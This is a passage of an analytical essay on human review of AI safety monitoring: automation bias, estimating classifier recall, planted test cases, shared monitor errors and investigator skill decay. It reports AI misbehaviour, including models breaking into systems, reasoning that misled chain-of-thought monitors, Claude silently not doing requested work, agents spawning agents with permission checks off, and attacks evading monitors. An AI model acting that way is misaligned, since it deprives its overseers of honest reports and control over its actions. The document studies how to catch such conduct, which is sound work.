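The researchers repeated the quotations experiment with more ratings per sentence. The majority verdict on the 280 sentences was now 84.5% accurate, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Across all 1,918 sentences, that means about 167 mistakes, compared with 205 when people worked without help and 236 for the fact-checker alone. People from the earlier experiments could take part, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

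A later round suggests that practice matters a great deal. By then, individuals working without help had improved to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate on sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low. Experienced investigators are probably more like these practised people than the beginners, so a persuasive explanation may harm their accuracy more.

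RSNA, a society of radiologists, reports that Dratsch recommended showing the probability of each AI output to reduce automation bias. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments cast doubt on this remedy, because adding a well-calibrated confidence score to the verdict did not prevent over-reliance.

The study has important limits as a guide to misuse and misalignment review. Its sentences weren't written to deceive a reviewer, whereas a malicious user may include a reassuring cover story that software quotes as evidence. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold and measured its benefit on the same sentences, which may exaggerate the benefit. Finally, a fact-checker can search the web for an answer, but no public source records whether an anonymous user is a chemistry teacher.

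### A follow-up on safety tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks were closer to misalignment review, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The majority verdict of three people working without help was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI was right on 65.3%. People were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have reached 78.0%.

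The researchers tried two kinds of help. One showed three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason but without the AI's confidence. The other divided the question into smaller parts and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on items the AI got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% with either kind of help.

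Hiding the AI's preferred answer among alternatives did not solve the problem. On a test of whether models were lying, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people picking from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, well below chance. The reason given for the preferred answer may have been more convincing, even without a label marking it as the AI's choice.

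People who had help were also less likely to notice unsafe plans. In one test, people correctly identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% when they saw candidate answers, and 84.9% when the AI divided the question. Shi and colleagues treat these results as observational because the study compared groups without establishing that the help caused the differences.

Choosing automatically between the human and AI answers also helped little. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of people or AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone. The larger gain in the fact-checking study probably depended on a confidence score that reliably showed where the AI was weak, and many classifiers lack such a score.

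### Judging first, giving reasons and adding readers

If an explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer, one remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see it. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that measures such as asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its review software based on what staff like could pick the wrong design.

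For a short conversation, it takes little extra effort for the reviewer to read the material and record a provisional verdict before seeing the classifier's score and reasons. If the two disagree, the reviewer can look again, and the company has a record of what the reviewer thought unaided. The reviewer isn't fully independent, because any case in the queue has already been flagged by a classifier. But hiding the score still keeps the reviewer from knowing whether the classifier rated the case barely suspicious or almost certain.

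This doesn't work for a 34-hour agent run, which nobody can read in full for every alert. For runs that long, the software could point to relevant passages without giving a conclusion, much like the quotations in the fact-checking study. Reviewers could still miss evidence outside those passages, so they would need time to explore the rest of the run.

Requiring investigators to give a written reason for every dismissal is meant to keep them from dismissing valid alerts. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. That supports holding investigators accountable for their decisions, but it doesn't show that giving written reasons makes them dismiss fewer valid alerts.

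Written reasons also take time. In the running example, reviewers who miss 20% of violations and wrongly act on 5% of innocent cases dismiss about 9,500 alerts a day. If each reason takes a minute, the requirement adds about 159 hours of work a day, or 20 full shifts. Reviewers under that pressure will soon paste the same sentence every time. It would be more practical to require reasons only for high-scoring or severe alerts, and to ask for the specific fact in the record that makes the case harmless. Alerts about Anthropic's training environments are good candidates for this requirement, because there are far fewer environments than conversations and each wrong dismissal can do more damage.

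A second reader can catch mistakes that a form would miss. Suppose another reviewer with the same error rates rereads every alert that the first one dismissed. If their mistakes are independent, the share of flagged violations that both miss falls from 20% to 4%, and they find about 15 more violations each day. The extra reading takes about 635 hours a day, or 42 hours for each additional violation found. If the second reader would miss half of the violations that the first one missed, that rises to 67 hours. The share of innocent cases that at least one reviewer wrongly acts on also rises, from 5% to nearly 10%.

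People who work together find it hard to judge independently. In another simulated flight study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews, whose members looked at the same displays, were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. In the fact-checking study, people rated the sentences separately, and their majority verdicts were clearly more accurate than individual verdicts. A company that can assign second readers only to its most serious alerts should hide the first reader's decision from them and give them the original record to read before any summary.

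## Finding what the classifiers missed

Adding reviewers can't catch violations that the classifier never flagged. Suppose the classifier in the running example missed 500 violations a day instead of five. Reviewers would still get about 10,095 alerts, 95 of them real violations, and every figure they could calculate from the queue would stay the same, but the classifier's recall would be 16% instead of 95%. To estimate recall, a company needs evidence about the cases the classifier cleared. It can sample those cases, plant known violations, search old traffic again, or compare the classifier's alerts with leads from other sources.

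### What a clean sample proves

The five missed violations are among 9,989,905 cleared conversations. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding even one violation. For a 95% chance of finding one, people would have to read about 4.5 million of the day's conversations, which would take 300,000 hours.

A sample with no violations in it does at least limit how many there can be. If a share p of cleared conversations are violations, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so

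95% upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 conversations with no violations, the limit is 0.3%, or about 30,000 violations in a day's cleared traffic. The table shows the limits for larger samples that also contain no violations.

| Cleared conversations read | Hours of reading | Upper limit on violations missed per day | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
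| 1,000 | 67 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 667 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 6,667 | 300 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 66,667 | 30 | 76% |

These limits assume that people recognise every violation they read. If they miss 20% of them, the limits on missed violations rise by a quarter. Someone who has never found a violation in a random sample may well miss more than 20%.

The company can spread the reading over time. If people read 1,000 cleared conversations a day for a year and found no violations, the classifier would have missed at most about 82 a day on average, so its recall would be at least 54%. The reading would take about eight people working every day of the year. The estimate would also be an average over a year in which both the classifier and the people trying to get past it had changed.

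### Sampling near the threshold

A company is more likely to find missed violations if it reads more of the conversations that scored just below the alert threshold. In the running example, moving to the low threshold would add 90,003 alerts, four of them real, so that narrow band of scores contains four of the five missed violations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the band has a 4.3% chance of including at least one violation, nearly 90 times the chance for a sample of 1,000 from all cleared traffic.

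Because people read some scores more heavily than others, the company has to weight what they find:

estimated missed violations = sum over all score bands of (violations found ÷ share of the band read).

Reading 1,000 conversations a day from the band covers 1.1% of it, so each violation found represents about 90 in the band. Over 90 days, reviewers would expect to find four, which gives an estimate of 360 missed violations, or four a day, the correct rate for that band.

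If people also read 100 of the other 9.9 million conversations each day for 90 days and found nothing, there could still be 3,300 violations a day among those 9.9 million. Suppose a new kind of misuse gets very low scores and accounts for 500 violations a day. The sample near the threshold would contain none of them, and the 100-a-day sample would more likely than not miss them too.

Investigators can use more than classifier scores to decide where to look. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most useful for evaluating safety. OpenAI has also searched users' reactions for signs of trouble. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models. That gain is small compared with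 the gain from sampling near the threshold, but some failures show up only in the user's reaction. For example, one user complained that an Excel macro from ChatGPT had deleted all their data. The request had been ambiguous, and the mistake would have been hard to detect before the user ran the code.

The same search turned up possible misuse by accident. A model picked out one conversation because the user seemed distressed. The distress was in messages the user wanted ChatGPT to rewrite. These messages pleaded with another person for a gift card and may have been part of a scam.

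### Planted cases

When a company plants test cases, it knows in advance what the classifier should find, so it can count the misses directly. It still needs many cases to estimate the detection rate precisely. In Anthropic's April test, the second stage surfaced four of five planted transcripts, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. If it had surfaced 80 of 100, that range would have narrowed to 71–87%.

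That test also covered only one stage. A violation has to get through all of them before anyone acts on it, so if the stages make independent errors,

recall of the pipeline = share of traffic read × first-stage recall × second-stage recall × reader's recall.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary of the company's 186-page risk assessment, reports that by August about half of the text from Anthropic's agent scaffolds reached the monitor that also reads prompts. If the first stage then caught 95% of the violations in that half, the second kept 80% of those and the reader recognised 80% of what was left, the pipeline would catch only about 30% of all violations, even though each stage after the sampling catches at least 80% of the violations it receives.

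Sampling can miss far more than that. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a run with 100 exchanges has an 18% chance of having at least one exchange sampled, and one exchange may not show what the run was doing.

Anthropic had tested the second stage further by August. According to the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the stage removed all but about one in 185 false alarms, but in two of the tests it also dropped most of the real cases. He points out that such losses matter less if they are random. If the pipeline catches 40% of a model's harmful actions and misses the rest at random, a model that acts five times has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. But if the pipeline always drops a certain kind of action, the model can repeat it indefinitely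 without being caught. A company should therefore record which planted cases the pipeline dropped, as well as how many.

Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant. In April, Anthropic tested its prompt-and-completion monitor on several collections of transcripts. The monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real ones that staff had chosen because the model was reckless or created a security risk. Seven transcripts are too few to show that real cases are harder to catch. More worryingly, the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a METR staff member had devised. A single recall figure for this monitor would not show how much less often it catches a capable adversary than a careless model.

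OpenAI evaluates its monitoring through tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. The audits are an important complement to the tests and red-teaming because they use cases that nobody wrote for a test.

Planted cases can also show that a classifier isn't running at all, and very few are needed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the replies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and flag logging. With no flags in the log, reviewers received no alerts, and an empty queue looks the same when a classifier is off as when there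 is no misuse.

One planted request a day on each platform would probably have exposed the fault within a week. A working classifier with 95% recall would miss five independent test requests in a row about once in three million times. The same request could check that the alert reached a reviewer, which testing the classifier alone would not do. Planted cases can also help train reviewers, but this check needs no particular skill from the person who receives the alert.

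### Searching old traffic again

After Anthropic discovered the gap, it had to check about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message the contractors had sent for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tested the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

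The 30 random transcripts don't show what Sonnet 5 missed, because they came from the testing exercises and not from the traffic it had cleared. Even 30 clean transcripts from the cleared traffic would have ruled out only a violation rate above about 10%. The exercises could have provided a better test, because contractors spent part of those eleven months deliberately asking for dangerous material. Anthropic therefore had a large set of planted cases without having to write them. If Anthropic knows which transcripts came from the exercises, it could calculate what share of the dangerous requests Sonnet 5 flagged.

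Sampling people instead of exchanges would also help. Anthropic's reassurance depends partly on the view that a would-be weapon maker would need sustained help over weeks. Each contractor had about 2,660 exchanges on average, so 3,000 random exchanges would show very little of almost any contractor's work. Finding no serious misusers in the full histories of 3,000 random contractors would put the total at no more than about 50, provided that the reviewers could recognise one. Reviewing full histories would take much longer, and the company would probably have to rely on summaries, which share some of the classifier's weaknesses.

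The Next Web reports that Anthropic concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic also raised its February risk rating for these weapons from very low to low. That seems right, because the gap revealed a weakness in how the company checks its safeguards, and rescanning one set of platforms for one kind of harm doesn't fix that weakness.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins failed differently, by missing a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Reading the other 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to do the search quickly. US Representative Casar's office asked the company in a letter whether it could affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. To answer a question like that, a company first has to show that it has a complete list of places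 to search, preferably compiled by someone who isn't doing the searching.

The wider search of 481 million transcripts also covered non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents that other agents had started. Its first stage passed Claude only the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found all four known incidents again, but a search with a recall as low as 40% could have done the same, and Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it designed the search. The result is still good evidence that there were few similar break-ins. It is much weaker evidence about other misconduct, because the first stage would have missed a model that sabotaged its work without going online.

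A company can search again only if it still has the data. For its most capable models, Anthropic is moving toward keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none. It said in the August assessment that it had caught several attacks made through stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time, as ai.rud.is reports. Thirty days is enough to connect the parts of a short campaign, but searching 30 days of customers' traffic would not have turned up a seven-month-old break-in like the fourth one.

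### Shared errors

A second automated check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the PyPI incident, the model's reasoning misled the monitors that relied on its chain of thought, and another monitor reading the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. A second check can therefore be useful even if it runs on the same model, as long as it doesn't start from the same account of events.

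Monitors with other designs also did better. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic trained a model to introduce flaws into code. The company's alignment audit, a set of tests before release, missed the problem, but its monitoring caught the harmful behaviour.

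If two detection methods are independent, a company can estimate the recall of one by checking how many of the other's findings it also caught. Suppose tips from users reveal ten violations, and the classifier had already flagged six of them. That suggests a recall of 60%, although with only ten cases anything from 26% to 88% is plausible. OpenAI made this kind of comparison and found that its monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported. If there were ten reports, the monitor's recall for such conduct is probably at least 74%. If there were three, it could be as low as 37%.

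Shared errors make the estimated catch rate too high. Suppose there are 100 violations, and neither of two monitors can detect 20 of them. Each monitor independently catches 90% of the other 80, which is 72, and both catch about 65 of the same ones. Each list then contains about 90% of the violations on the other, so someone comparing them would conclude that each monitor catches 90% of all violations, when the true figure is 72%. Tips from people can have a milder form of the same problem, because people tend to report obvious misconduct, which a monitor is also more likely to catch.

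The same difficulty arises when one model grades another. Anthropic tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. But Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, so an error common to Claude models could have affected both the monitor and the grade. Transcripts that researchers chose without using model scores provide better evidence. People read them and found that the automated scorers had missed few important things, and saw no signs of deliberate tampering with scores.

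### Leads that no classifier produced

Anthropic learned of several of its failures because a person noticed something. In April 2026 an outside tip led the company to contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. Access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of finding out, so nearly all the delay was in detection. According to thezvi, events at OpenAI prompted the company's first search for break-ins.

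Staff found another problem by reading a model's work. As part of a safety experiment, Anthropic had asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but didn't make clear that it was refusing to invent new ones. Researchers discovered this three days later, when they went through the notebook and saw that what they had asked for was missing. Claude had not obviously broken any rule, and a monitor looking for sabotage or theft might have classified its work as normal.

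Sometimes a problem is discovered only because it causes harm. The two accidental deletions of computing jobs that Anthropic's second stage filtered out had at least triggered flags. In another case, Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. No one knew about these agents until one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

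Leads like these are a poor basis for estimating how much the classifiers miss, because nobody knows what share of misconduct people notice. Inconspicuous harm is especially unlikely to produce a complaint. But a single lead can reveal an entire category that the classifiers don't cover, while a random sample of a few thousand conversations almost never will. Companies should make it easy for users, contractors and staff to report something that merely seems odd, and should record whether a classifier had flagged it. To help the software detect oddities too, thezvi suggests that monitors flag anything whose purpose they can't determine, and that every output have at least a small random chance of review.

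### How much time to spend outside the queue

Reading alerts is by far the fastest way to find violations. In the running example, it takes about nine hours per violation, assuming that reviewers miss a fifth of those they see. Reading traffic scored just below the threshold takes about 1,500 hours per violation, and reading cleared traffic at random takes about 133,000. A company that judged reviewers only by the number of violations they caught would have no reason to assign anyone to read anything but alerts.

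The company would then not know if its recall had fallen to 16%. A reasonable starting point for misuse review is to spend about a fifth of people's time outside the queue, or 135 of the 673 hours a day in the example. The time should come from the lowest-scoring alerts. Alerts between the example's threshold and the high threshold take about 40 hours of reading per violation, so the company would give up about three flagged violations a day. The table shows one way to use the hours.

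| Work | Hours a day | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading random cleared conversations | 10 | A year without a violation would limit the average missed to about 550 a day |
| Reading just below the threshold | 25 | About six violations a year, and a rough estimate for that band |
| Writing planted cases and tracing the ones that get lost | 10 | Early warning of broken classifiers, and recall for known kinds of misuse |
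| Following leads and searching for new methods | 90 | Operations and methods that the classifiers don't recognise |

Investigators spend most of their time on leads because their judgement can make the most difference there. Suppose each lead takes 40 hours, and one in 20 uncovers an operation with 20 violations that the classifier missed. That comes to 40 hours per violation, the same as for the alerts the company gave up. The investigators would also have learned how each operation worked, which could help the classifier catch the next one.

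The one-fifth share is a judgement based on invented figures, and a company should change it as evidence comes in. If investigators keep finding operations that the classifiers missed, they should get more time for this work. If they follow good leads for months and find only violations that the classifiers had already flagged, some of that time should return to the queue. Investigators should clear any backlog of severe alerts before they search for missed violations.

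Looking for what the classifiers missed justifies a larger share of investigators' time in misalignment review, perhaps a third, because shared errors are more dangerous there and alerts can be few enough to leave time for other work. If Anthropic's researchers chose ten of their 50 weekly runs at random, they would read 520 random runs a year. Finding no misconduct in them would show only that fewer than about 0.6% of runs contained misconduct the researchers could recognise, which is no protection against rare sabotage. But they would probably see the ordinary carelessness that a filter built for catastrophic risks discards, and they could spend the rest of the time reviewing work that puzzled the employees who had asked for it.

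## How investigators lose their skills

Reading random runs and following leads both depend on people who can recognise misconduct that no classifier has flagged. An investigator may lose this ability through lack of use, which is called skill decay. A newcomer may never gain it, because software does the work that used to teach beginners. Researchers call this never-skilling (The Next Web, *Never-skilling*). An investigator's skill may also be intact but out of date because offenders have changed their methods.

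A company could tell these problems apart by giving people old and new kinds of case to judge without software.

| Problem | Old kinds of case | New kinds of case | Past unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Skill never learned | Poor | Poor | None, or poor |
| Skill out of date | Good | Poor | Good |

The test has to be unaided because people's results with AI are a bad guide to what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They did better while using AI than they did alone afterwards. In the last round, people who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may be due to weaker solvers asking more often.

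Outdated skills are easy to overlook because the investigator may still be practising every day. For example, an investigator might have learned in 2024 to treat technical sophistication as a sign of government backing. Anthropic has since dropped that rule of thumb, but the investigator could keep applying it fluently and be wrong more often each year.

### What fades without use

The standard review of skill decay, a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, found that people lose more of a trained or acquired skill the longer they go without using it, according to Bet On It's *Forgetting*. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) points out that earlier reviews reached this conclusion from a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short gaps. The 2025 review draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, but it covers skills that involve physical movement,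 which matter little in an investigator's work.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* is another meta-analysis, on a subject closer to office work. It found more decay after longer gaps, on more mentally demanding tasks, and on "closed-loop" tasks, which have a definite beginning and end, like a pre-flight check. Investigation skills might therefore fade quickly because the work is mentally demanding, or slowly because it is open-ended. Investigators may be more likely to forget the fixed steps for escalating a dangerous alert, especially if their team goes months without using them.

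Most of this research concerns people who stopped doing a task altogether. Investigators, much like airline pilots, stop doing only the parts that software has taken over.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a navigation computer. The researchers switched off different automated systems and graded how well the pilots managed without them.

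The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the steering aids off, but when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course only once in 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed in seven.

They did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer, which none of them practised. Only one pilot made no significant errors. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Nearly all of them could still operate the old radio equipment, but they had lost their sense of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

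The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings. When the altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. So did seven of the pilots who checked. An investigator could make the same mistake by saying that a monitor's verdict looks odd and then acting on it anyway.

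The study has no measurements of these pilots from before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did measure such a loss. Researchers trained people to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their mental skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

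Pilots whose thoughts wandered more in the simulator also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). One explanation is that pilots keep their skills only if they follow closely what the computer is doing. This is only plausible, because the study had 16 people and did not experiment on attention itself. If it is right, an investigator who works through an automated investigation step by step would lose less skill than one who reads only the conclusion.

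### The endoscopy study

The most widely discussed evidence that AI itself erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

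Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and they may have seen different patients. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls this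 an important omission because the time spent could greatly affect how many adenomas doctors find. She also notes that the paper doesn't make clear how patients came to be in the later group without AI.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that did use AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found unaided a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it if busier doctors or different patients explained part of the decline. Five of the doctors, whose combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Some of their decline may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

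Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience and kept doing colonoscopies without AI throughout, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less thoroughly on days without them. That change of habit could reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

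Two other studies found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre that had installed AI in half its rooms.

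| Study | Doctors | When the later unaided examinations took place | Detection before AI | Detection later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | While they used AI on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After AI was gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After AI was gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | 53, no novices | While AI was in use in other rooms | Not comparable | No decline over time |

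The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least five millimetres, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. The rise among the less experienced doctors disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The data are still consistent with a true fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off once they stop using it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three-year study also tested doctors who were still using AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study's research team included developers of the software.

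In December 2025, Budzyń and colleagues wrote in response to letters about their paper that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. Together, the three studies make a large, permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely, but a temporary drop in effort when the software is off is still quite possible.

### Learning with an assistant

The evidence on people who are still learning is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

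The Next Web reports that programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The group without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin credit for much of that group's learning.

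Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the experiment shows experienced people failing to learn a new tool. It doesn't show whether beginners would fail to learn a profession. It also tested participants immediately and didn't check what they remembered later. For an AI company, the closest parallel is an experienced investigator who asks a model to explain an unfamiliar kind of malware.

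Other experiments found conflicting average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The review also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. In both cases, the results varied with how people used the AI, in the same direction as in the Trio experiment. In the first trial, people who asked for explanations kept their gains, and in the other trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

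### Which parts of the job are most exposed

These studies tested pilots, doctors, programmers and students, not investigators at AI companies. The ratings below are therefore judgements, based on which tested skill each part of an investigator's job most resembles.

| Part of the job | Closest evidence | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | Pilots diagnosing faulty instruments | High |
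| Linking accounts | Pilots navigating without the computer | High |
| Technical knowledge | Programmers learning a new library | High for newcomers, moderate for experts |
| Recognising patterns | Doctors looking for adenomas | Moderate, and soon out of date |
| Knowing policy | No close match | Low, since people can look it up |
| Writing up | Students writing essays with AI | Low for the writing itself |

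To link accounts, an investigator has to remember which ones share a host, a payment method or a turn of phrase, and revise those connections as evidence comes in. The pilots struggled with this kind of mental tracking after years of letting a computer track their position. A tool that draws the network of accounts saves hours, but an investigator who only looks at the finished drawing may not notice that one link is based on a coincidence.

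The skill of forming hypotheses is at risk for a similar reason. The pilots mostly noticed when an instrument reading was odd, but they were worse at working out what could explain it and checking it against another source. OpenAI's automated investigators now do much of this kind of work before its employees see a case. Practice on known problems may not be enough to preserve the skill. Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

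Recognising patterns gets a lower rating because the colonoscopy results are mixed and experts still see many cases. The larger problem for this skill is that fraud campaigns, unlike adenomas, change in appearance from one year to the next.

Investigators are less likely to lose their skill at writing up cases, but their write-ups used to reveal when their other skills had declined. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers a trial of 117 students in which ChatGPT improved their essays without any detectable difference in how much they learned. When a model drafts a case report, a manager can no longer assume from clear, well-organised writing that the investigator understands the case.

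### When the routine cases disappear

Routine cases are also how newcomers learn. A beginner who has judged several hundred obvious scams knows what an ordinary scam looks like and can notice an unusual one. If a classifier takes over the obvious cases, the current team gets more done, but future investigators have less to learn from.

Suppose a newcomer needs to judge 200 real violations, with an experienced colleague checking, before working alone. A reviewer in the running example sees about one real violation a shift, so training takes roughly a year. If software handles nine in ten of those violations, training takes about nine years. The company could instead divide the remaining violations among a tenth as many newcomers, who would learn at the original pace. In either case, newcomers would start with the violations that software found hardest.

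This damage can begin while the current experts are as good as ever. If a company has 20 expert investigators, 15% of them leave each year and no newcomer becomes good enough to replace them, 12 remain after three years and nine after five. A test of the remaining experts would show no decline. The company might not notice the shortage, since software would be handling most of the work investigators used to do.

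It is unclear how much this happens in practice. Medical researchers who warned about never-skilling in May 2026 acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of it from medical training, according to The Next Web. The Norwegian study doesn't provide any either. Even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase.

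AI might also teach people better than routine work did. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School told JMIR that it can give students far more cases than any single hospital could, along with instant feedback. An AI company that automates review still has an archive of past cases to teach from, but beginners no longer have an everyday reason to work through them, so the company has to pay for training that it once got as a by-product. A model that teaches can also cause what the medical researchers call mis-skilling, where the learner accepts one of the model's errors and remembers it as fact.

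### When a skill is safe to lose

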